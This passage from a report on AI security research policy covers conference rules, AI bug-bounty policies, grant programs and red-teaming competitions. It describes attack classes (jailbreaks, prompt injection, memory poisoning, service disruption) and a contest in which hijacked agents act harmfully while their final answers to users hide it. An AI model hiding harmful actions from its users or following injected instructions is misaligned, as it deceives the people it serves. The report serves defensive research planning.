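| NDSS 2027 | Possible rejection without review if the main contribution is to AI | A report, or at least a plan, for high-impact flaws |

ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* has the most demanding requirements. Authors have to describe the attacker, the exposed parts of the system, how far the attack generalizes and how practical it is. Collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes" are out of scope, which would exclude the weakest jailbreak papers. USENIX asks for the same four elements and rejects papers without review if they don't interest the wider systems-security community.

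These rules are too recent to have affected most of the papers in Zhang's sample, so the high ratio at USENIX Security doesn't show that the rules failed. They also let authors argue that an attack is practical without citing an incident, a cost estimate or a survey of what attackers can reach. Apruzzese and colleagues found only three conference papers that gave an attack's cost in money, and a general discussion of practicality might not change that.

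The requirement for generality could even discourage work on some neglected threats. ACM CCS gives the example of showing that an attack works across several model architectures. A researcher can easily do this with a jailbreak by sending it to ten chatbots. An attack on an agent's memory may depend on the software around the model, as Dash and colleagues found when results differed widely between two agents using the same model. A reviewer could consider such an attack too specific, although companies can learn from the difference which designs are safer.

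The topic lists don't obviously favor attacks. The IEEE S&P call for papers, *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, lists four machine-learning topics. Only one concerns new attacks, while the other three concern protecting models and data or verifying their properties. Yet in Zhang's sample, the conference had three attack papers for each defense paper. Its reviewers may still favor attacks in ways the list doesn't show. The conference publishes a short statement with each accepted paper giving the reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns, so researchers could compare how reviewers discuss attacks and defenses, but only in accepted papers.

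Recent changes to USENIX's rules could encourage some kinds of study and discourage others. For 2026, USENIX invited papers that repeat earlier studies, whether they confirm or refute the results, and required authors to give reviewers access to code and data on submission. For 2027, it no longer accepts replications as a separate type of paper, which could make it harder to publish corrections like those membership inference needed. USENIX has also added measurement studies of fraud, malware and other cybercrime to its topics, and scientific rigor to its criteria for judging papers. A study of what attackers do to deployed AI systems might now fit the conference better.

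Ethics rules may push researchers away from deployed products. USENIX expects anyone who experiments on a live service to consider the cost to its operator and the risk to other users, and to look for safer alternatives. A researcher can avoid most of these concerns by testing a private copy of an open model. But most researchers already attacked their own models before 2022, so the practice is older than the current guidelines.

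### Which reports AI companies accept

In their disclosure rules, conferences assume that someone at the affected company will receive the report. Piao and colleagues collected the reporting policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, chosen from lists compiled by the market-research firm Gartner. They found that 96 (36%) had no public way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran bug bounty programs, which pay for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports under a formal policy without paying. The rest gave only a security contact. A researcher who can't reach a company can turn to a coordinating body, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, but that takes more effort than filling in a form.

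Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often these policies accepted or excluded the main types of attack. Each type appears in fewer than half of them, so the numbers are small.

| Type of attack | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
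| Membership inference and similar attacks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Excessive use of computing resources | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

Companies were more willing to accept flaws that their policies defined by their effect on security, such as access to another customer's data, and accepted 91% of these entries. A prompt injection that exposes private messages could therefore qualify even under a policy that never mentions AI. The coding company Cursor, for example, had no AI rules in its policy but still fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

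The companies exclude jailbreaks and other AI problems partly for practical reasons. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI argued that problems in a model aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly. Other companies cited irreproducible results or too little effect on security. These reasons make sense for a program that pays for repairable flaws, but a jailbreak that provides dangerous information can harm people outside the session.

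Some companies have moved the other way. Anthropic extended its bounty program to attacks on its models' safeguards. Of the 33 programs that published prices for AI flaws, 20 priced them like other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program's top payment for an AI flaw exceeded its top payment for an ordinary one.

### Whether bounties steer researchers

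Bounties don't seem to determine which topics academics study. If they did, researchers would publish many papers on extraction and few on jailbreaks, but the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected are closer to the reverse.

The timing is also evidence against a strong effect. According to Piao and colleagues, researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company explicitly accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. About 70% of the mentions of AI in disclosure policies date from 2023 and 2024. Policies written then can't have influenced topics that researchers chose earlier, and companies may have added some attacks to their lists because of the papers.

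Bounties could still affect people who don't write papers. Earlier studies of ordinary software found that bounty programs increase the number of reported flaws, and many of those reports never become public. A skilled tester who earns a living from bounties has little reason to spend a month on a jailbreak that most companies won't pay for. Paper counts leave out this work, so they can't show whether bounties change what professional testers work on.

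Excluding jailbreaks from rewards might encourage papers about them, because researchers have less reason to wait before publishing if they can't earn a reward and the company doesn't plan to fix what they found. This is speculation, and researchers might instead choose to study problems that a company would fix.

Legal protection may matter more to academics than money. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies. Without that promise, studying an open model on one's own computer is safer than studying a company's working product. That would favor research on attacks against isolated models over research on attacks against complete agents with tools and memory.

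Slow manipulation of an agent fits these policies badly. It has no separate category among the types of flaw that Piao and colleagues found listed in the policies, so a researcher would have to describe it by its effect, such as an action the user never authorized. A false memory that leads to a fraudulent payment would probably qualify. An agent that gradually comes to favor one supplier might not, because it never exceeds its permissions and the researcher may not be able to reproduce the change.

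It can also be unclear who should receive the report. A flaw may result from one company's model, another's memory software and a third's tool. About half of the companies that develop models mentioned AI in their policies, compared with 17% of other AI companies. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model forward relevant reports or say whose model they use.

The study compares policies, not researchers' decisions, and leaves the effect of different policies on reporting to future work. Comparing reports before and after a change might help, since companies made 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and 2025. If reports of prompt injection rose at companies that began accepting them but not at similar companies that didn't, the policy change would be a plausible cause.

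### Whether a young field should study attacks first

The main objection to Zhang's argument is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Defenses built too early may address the wrong threat or give false confidence. Attack research can also show that a danger is smaller than people thought, as Du and colleagues found for some attacks on federated learning. On this view, one would expect attack papers to outnumber defense papers in a young field.

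Zhang calls this a strong alternative but gives two reasons to doubt that it applies to the whole field. First, researchers have spent years mapping adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction, so another attack in those areas may be worth less than a better defense. Second, if the gap were only a feature of an early stage, it should shrink as the field matures, but in Zhang's data it opened around 2016, widened from 2017 to 2022 and was largest in 2021.

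The point about well-mapped areas is convincing, but the trend is weaker evidence. Zhang measures the gap as a difference between two numbers, which can grow just because the field does. If researchers published 12 attacks and 10 defenses in one year, and 120 attacks and 100 defenses several years later, the gap would grow from 2 to 20 while the ratio stayed the same. The narrowing after 2022 isn't evidence for either side, because reviews take time to write and so miss recent papers. New technology also keeps creating early-stage areas. Membership inference was an established topic when language models arrived, but nobody yet knew how well it would work on them.

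Another objection is that the field already has enough defenses and companies need help using them. A defense may go unused because it slows a system down or requires new hardware, and another paper wouldn't solve that. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, but replies that knowledge that companies keep private doesn't give researchers a shared record of what works.

A single ratio for the whole field is of limited use, as research on agents shows. Few papers study attacks that unfold over several sessions, so researchers still need to do basic work to map them. Researchers have proposed many safeguards for agents, but Truong-Le and colleagues found that these are often untested against the attacks they are meant to stop. A paper that tests an existing safeguard against a multi-session attack would help with both problems, but Zhang's method might leave it out because the method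 excludes benchmarks and papers that are not mainly about attack or defense.

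## Ways to move research toward neglected threats

A funder or conference that wants more work on neglected threats first has to choose among them. A low paper count isn't reason enough to pick one, since a threat may have few papers because it is minor or because research can do little about it.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose each doubling of the number of papers on an attack class brings the same benefit, so going from 10 papers to 20 helps as much as going from 350 to 700. The total benefit then grows with the logarithm of the number of papers, and one more paper is worth roughly:

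value of one more paper = harm × tractability ÷ papers already written

Harm is the damage the attacks are likely to do, and tractability is how easily research can reduce that damage. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Crowded class | Neglected class |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 100 | 30 |
| Tractability | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Papers already written | 700 | 20 |
| Value of one more paper | 0.029 | 0.15 |

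An additional paper on the neglected class is worth about five times as much as one on the well-studied class, even though the neglected class does less harm and is harder to make progress on.

The order reverses if the neglected class's harm is below about 6, not 30. It also reverses if the class already has more than 105 papers, but a counting error that large is unlikely. Even if the count missed papers at the same rate as the database that Iyer and colleagues used, the true number would be only about 65. Harm estimates are much less certain because incident records are so incomplete. Tractability estimates are also largely guesswork, but the choice will usually depend on the harm estimate.

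Ranking classes by their research-to-incident ratio is a simpler version of this rule. If every incident does equal harm and every class is equally tractable, the class with the lowest ratio gets the highest priority.

Researchers can follow the rule without abandoning crowded topics. If they could divide the same 720 papers from scratch, the best split would be proportional to harm times tractability, which gives 626 papers (87%) to the crowded class and 94 to the neglected one. So researchers could be right to write mostly about jailbreaks and still write too little about another threat.

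Using the logarithm means assuming that the first few papers on a topic are the most valuable. That may be wrong for attacks that unfold over many sessions, because early studies may achieve little until somebody has built the test environments.

### How US medical funding compares with disease burden

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has much better data on harm than AI security does. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared the NIH's 1996 spending on each disease with six measures of the disease's burden on society. Spending was unrelated to the number of new cases, existing cases or days in hospital. It was weakly correlated with deaths (0.40) and years of life lost (0.42), and more strongly with years of healthy life lost (0.62). Even that last measure accounted for only about 38% of the variation in spending (0.62 squared).

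AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received relatively generous funding by all three measures that predicted spending, while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, conditions around birth and peptic ulcers received relatively little. For some other diseases, whether funding was relatively generous depended on the measure used.

Burden also doesn't measure how much good more research would do. By 1996, doctors could already cure many peptic ulcers with antibiotics, so low research spending on them may have been sensible.

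A later study, *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases*, found that NIH spending on 107 diseases in 2008 was strongly related to the deaths and hospitalizations they caused. The two studies used different measures and sets of diseases, so they don't show that the NIH had improved.

AI security has no equivalent of death statistics, so which threats look neglected will depend even more on the measure used. The safest candidates for more research are threats that look neglected on several measures with different flaws. Service disruption is one candidate, because it has few papers by every count and practitioners have become more concerned about it, though nobody has a good estimate of the harm it does.

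### What it costs to change a researcher's topic

After choosing a topic, a funder has to persuade people to work on it. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate the cost of doing so. Scientists can propose their own topics to the NIH, but the agency also sets money aside for calls on topics it chooses. Myers measured how closely scientists' earlier papers matched each call and looked at who applied.

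Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early draft, which estimates that moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The two figures are consistent if an ordinary grant pays about $330,000 a year.

One standard deviation is a small move. In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The scientist's next project could be a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, or a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, each at a different distance from the first project.

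The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A funder could therefore reach it without quadrupling the size of its grants. If applicants normally have a one-in-five chance, a call that doubled the grant size and funded two in five applicants would also quadruple expected funding.

Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, describes the same draft but puts the premium at about 65% while also giving the extra $1 million a year. Both numbers could be right only if the ordinary grant were about $1.5 million a year, which is at least twice the annual value of the targeted grants Dinerstein describes. Myers's appendix also confirms the fourfold figure.

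Similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder that wants research on memory poisoning would probably do better to approach prompt injection researchers than to offer more money to image recognition specialists.

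Changing topics may be cheaper in AI security than in medicine. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an AI security researcher can often reuse the same computers and models. But a new topic still takes time to learn, and researchers have their own interests.

Researchers who move to neglected threats may also set back their careers. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), a study of millions of papers and patents, found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown over the past five decades. This may be partly because newcomers do weaker work, but a paper on a neglected topic may also have less impact because few other people work on it. Either way, the researcher takes the career risk while others get much of the benefit, which is a reason to subsidize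 the move.

The published version of Myers's study is more favorable to targeted grants than the draft was. The draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about the same, while the published abstract adds that targeted grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. Whether researchers stay with the new topic is less clear. Dinerstein reports that targeted grants increased publications by 16% to 24%, but that many researchers returned to their earlier interests when the money ran out. If this secondhand account of a draft is right, a single call for proposals may produce some papers without creating a lasting field.

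### Current grants for agent security

Several funders now support research on the safety and security of AI agents. The largest program, *Scaling Trust* from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), funds tools and basic research for agents that deal with one another. ARIA is also part of the group behind the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund supported by leading AI companies and philanthropists, and the Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* covers security technologies for AI-related systems.

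| Program | Money available | Size of grants | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | £100,000 to £3 million, for 3 to 18 months | Quarterly reviews, with a cutoff on October 31, 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety fund | Up to $10 million | Up to $1 million, for one to two years | Closed August 8, 2026, with decisions due in autumn |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since 2023 | More than $5 million among the 11 newest grantees | Grantees announced after June 2025 |
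| Foresight Institute | $4.5–5.5 million a year in total | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Decisions within about eight weeks of each deadline |

The grant sizes and cutoff for Scaling Trust come from Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Scaling Trust - Tooling and Fundamental Research*.

These sums are small by Myers's estimate. If AI security researchers were as hard to move as biomedical ones, moving them would take grants four times the ordinary size, or about $1.3 million a year each. At that price, $10 million would pay for seven or eight grants for one year. But the AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, so money may be scarcer than willing researchers. Many of those applicants may already have been working on the topic, and they would be much cheaper to fund than people who have to change direction.

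The programs also don't closely match the gaps in the attack literature. Five of the 11 AI Safety Fund projects mention agents in their titles, but none mentions memory poisoning or service disruption. The $10 million fund is for research on risks among agents that different people or organizations deploy, so a study of how false memories slowly build up in one company's agent might not qualify.

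Grants can also reinforce existing research habits. Ísland.is's *Applications open for Horizon Europe cybersecurity grants* describes a 2026 European Union call for proposals on AI model security, which lists adversarial attacks, backdoors and data poisoning. The list isn't exhaustive, but applicants would find it easier to propose one of those familiar topics.

Adding one of the multi-agent fund's selection criteria could improve the priority rule. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers ask whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. Service disruption might score poorly on this test because the company running the model pays for the wasted computation and so has a reason to prevent the disruption. Memory poisoning might score better because a user who gets biased advice may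 never complain.

The funders' announcements don't report how many papers or safeguards earlier grants produced, and most of the programs are too new for a fair count. Counting grantees' papers wouldn't show how much research the grants caused, since some grantees would have done the work without one. A funder could compare the work of successful applicants with that of applicants who narrowly missed out, then repeat the comparison a few years after the grants end.

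### Benchmarks for untested attacks

A benchmark makes it easier for new teams to start working on a topic by giving them a ready-made test. Iyer and colleagues designed their grid of attacks partly for this purpose. A benchmark designer can pick the grid's untested cells, choose attack types from them, write test cases based on the published papers, and state which cells remain uncovered.

Iyer and colleagues also outline a benchmark for service disruption. It would set a budget for the attacker, such as a number of queries per minute, and a capacity for the defender. It would test attacks that exhaust computing power, distract a model with irrelevant material, or run up the operator's bill. For one type of attack, they drew on four existing papers to write a detailed specification.

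This method is better at finding gaps in testing than at discovering new attacks, because most of the attacks in the grid come from papers. The team's own entries, such as instructions hidden in calendar invitations, help a little.

Recent benchmarks for memory poisoning have begun to fill one gap, but it is too soon to say whether they have attracted researchers who would otherwise have studied something else.

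A popular benchmark can also lead to the kind of contest over success rates that Rando criticizes in jailbreak research. For example, a service disruption benchmark could produce dozens of papers, each presenting an attack that wastes slightly more computing time than the last. Designers could reduce this risk by replacing the test cases regularly and giving credit for new mechanisms or for attacks that need fewer resources.

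### Public red-teaming competitions

In a red-teaming competition, participants try to make AI systems misbehave, and the organizers pay for the best results. A large one ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, 62,000 successful attacks, and $171,800 in prizes. The prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack, excluding staff time and the cost of running the models.

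The competition also shows how hard attacks are to classify. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1.8 million submissions as prompt injections. Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming* calls the same event a "jailbreak showdown" and puts the number of participants at nearly 2,000.

Competition organizers can steer participants by deciding what counts as a win. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a later Gray Swan competition that focused on concealment, and calls concealment "critical but underexplored". An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that no model resisted them all. NIST, whose Center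 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the data, gives similar figures of over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts.

The competition therefore produced a large dataset on a neglected aspect of a well-studied attack. The dataset doesn't show how common concealed attacks are, because participants tried what the rules rewarded. Many of the 272,000 attempts were probably small variations on the same ideas, since each participant made almost 600 on average.

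Organizers could require the harm to occur several sessions after the attack, which would direct the same effort at long-horizon manipulation. Each attempt would take longer and cost more to run, so participants would make fewer of them, and organizers might need to offer larger prizes.

ARIA is planning something closer to this. In its Scaling Trust Arena, AI agents will run organizations in a small physical economy in the UK, where they trade, make payments and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the most successful organization, while others will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA promises a prize pool of several million pounds. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice *ARIA: Scaling Trust Arena* gives a budget of up to £10 million over up to three years to design and build the arena. An agent that trades for weeks would give attackers time to build trust or plant false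 records. But ARIA has moved the launch from the third quarter of 2026 to early 2027, so there are no results yet.

### Cost estimates and access to real systems

Conferences could change what researchers study by asking for different evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues propose that papers estimate what attacks and defenses cost, including people's working time. Criminals won't use an attack that costs more than it earns, and if a company doesn't expect an attack, it won't build a defense against it.

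Suppose each query costs one cent and skilled work costs $50 an hour. An attack that takes 300 queries and 40 hours of work costs $2,003, while one that takes 3,000 queries and one hour of work costs $80. Counting only queries would make the first attack look ten times better.

Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that threat models should describe the whole system instead of only the model. They also argue that a defense can be valuable even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common in practice. Accepting such defenses could make defense papers easier to publish. Zhang asks for this in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* but leaves the choice of incentives to future work.

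Cost estimates can't reveal every neglected threat, though. Researchers can estimate labor costs only roughly, and the estimates can quickly become outdated if AI tools start doing the work. A conference that rejected every paper on an expensive attack would have turned away early work on methods that later became cheap.

To make research more realistic, Apruzzese and colleagues want companies to offer bug bounties, make it easier for academics to work with them, and publish outlines of how their systems fit together. They also ask researchers to release their code under a "just culture", a term used in aviation and medicine for treating mistakes as something to learn from. Researchers would then have less to fear if someone found an error in their code, and others could correct it.

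Bounties haven't clearly changed what academics study. Access to company data has a better record, since it made possible the studies of a commercial phishing detector and of Perplexity's browser agent. But both studies depended on a company agreeing to share its data, and researchers can't count on that when the data would embarrass the company.

Musser and colleagues recommended in 2023 that organizations share information about attacks on their AI systems, and that governments provide test sites or enable audits as well as writing standards. They also called for public funding of open-source security tools. Scaling Trust now funds such tools and a test site, and government institutes in the UK and US have worked on the Gray Swan competitions. There has been less progress on sharing incident data, and most of the reporting schemes described earlier are still proposals or cover only the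 most serious cases.

### Past incidents and planners' mistakes

One objection to steering research is that incident records describe past attacks and can miss future ones, as they did with model extraction. The priority rule avoids this problem in principle because it uses expected harm, which can include attacks that haven't happened yet. Experiments and surveys of attackers' access can help estimate that harm. But forecasts are harder to check than records, and almost any researcher can claim that a favorite topic will matter someday.

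A second objection is that planners guess badly. They also face political pressure. According to Myers, members of the US Congress ask the NIH for research on particular diseases, often after lobbying by patient groups. Myers cites a study by Hegde and Sampat, which found that this lobbying tends to follow disease burden and scientific opportunity, so the pressure isn't necessarily harmful. NIH staff also reduce its effect by writing broad funding calls. When Congress asked for Zika research, the agency included a Zika vaccine in a call that also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

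Planners can limit the damage from a bad guess by shifting research in small steps. The next table uses the earlier invented example to show the net benefit of moving papers from the crowded class to the neglected one.

| Papers moved | Net benefit if the neglected class's harm is 30 | Net benefit if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 74 | 2.4 | −1.3 |

Moving 20 papers achieves more than 60% of the possible benefit if the planner is right, with about an eighth of the loss if the planner is wrong. The funder can then use the findings from those papers to improve its estimate of the harm before moving more.

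Even if nobody tries to steer researchers, existing benchmarks, easy access to chatbots and companies' disclosure rules influence what they study. Nobody chose that combination because it would reduce harm.

### Whether publishing neglected attacks helps attackers

Attackers can also get diminishing returns from research. They learn little from the 701st jailbreak paper, but they could learn a lot from the first detailed paper on a neglected attack, when defenders have few safeguards. Such a paper could therefore have negative tractability in the priority rule.

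This risk is greater for AI than for most software. Musser and colleagues warn that developers who can't fully fix a flaw in a model may keep the system online and try to limit the damage. The usual practice of waiting for a fix before publishing doesn't help if no fix is coming.

One reply is that attackers rarely use sophisticated research, as Google's search for planted instructions suggested. That is reassuring about complicated attacks, but others could easily copy simple ones, such as the links that companies used to alter assistants' memories.

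Another reply is that systems become secure only when many people try to break them. ARIA argues in its request for a partner to build the arena that "Security by Scrutiny is the only way to ensure these tools' robustness". This argument works best for systems whose owners can fix the flaws that testers find, and a test arena lets people look for those flaws without putting real customers at risk. The argument is less convincing for a widely used model with a flaw nobody knows how to fix.

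Researchers can also publish some of their results and restrict the rest. After the competition on concealed injections, the organizers gave each leading AI company the data on attacks against its own models and gave the full dataset to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. They published their code and part of the dataset. Outsiders can therefore study the general problem without getting every working attack.

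But restricting data makes results harder to check and can keep it from defenders who need it. A small company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not be entitled to the data, even though its customers face the same attacks. The institutes could test such agents on request and report which kinds of attack succeeded, without sharing the attack text.

Some research on neglected threats carries much less risk because it doesn't usually require publishing a new attack. Examples include measuring how often an attack occurs, testing existing safeguards and finding ways to remove poisoned memories. Many proposed safeguards for agents are still untested, so there is plenty of this work to fund.
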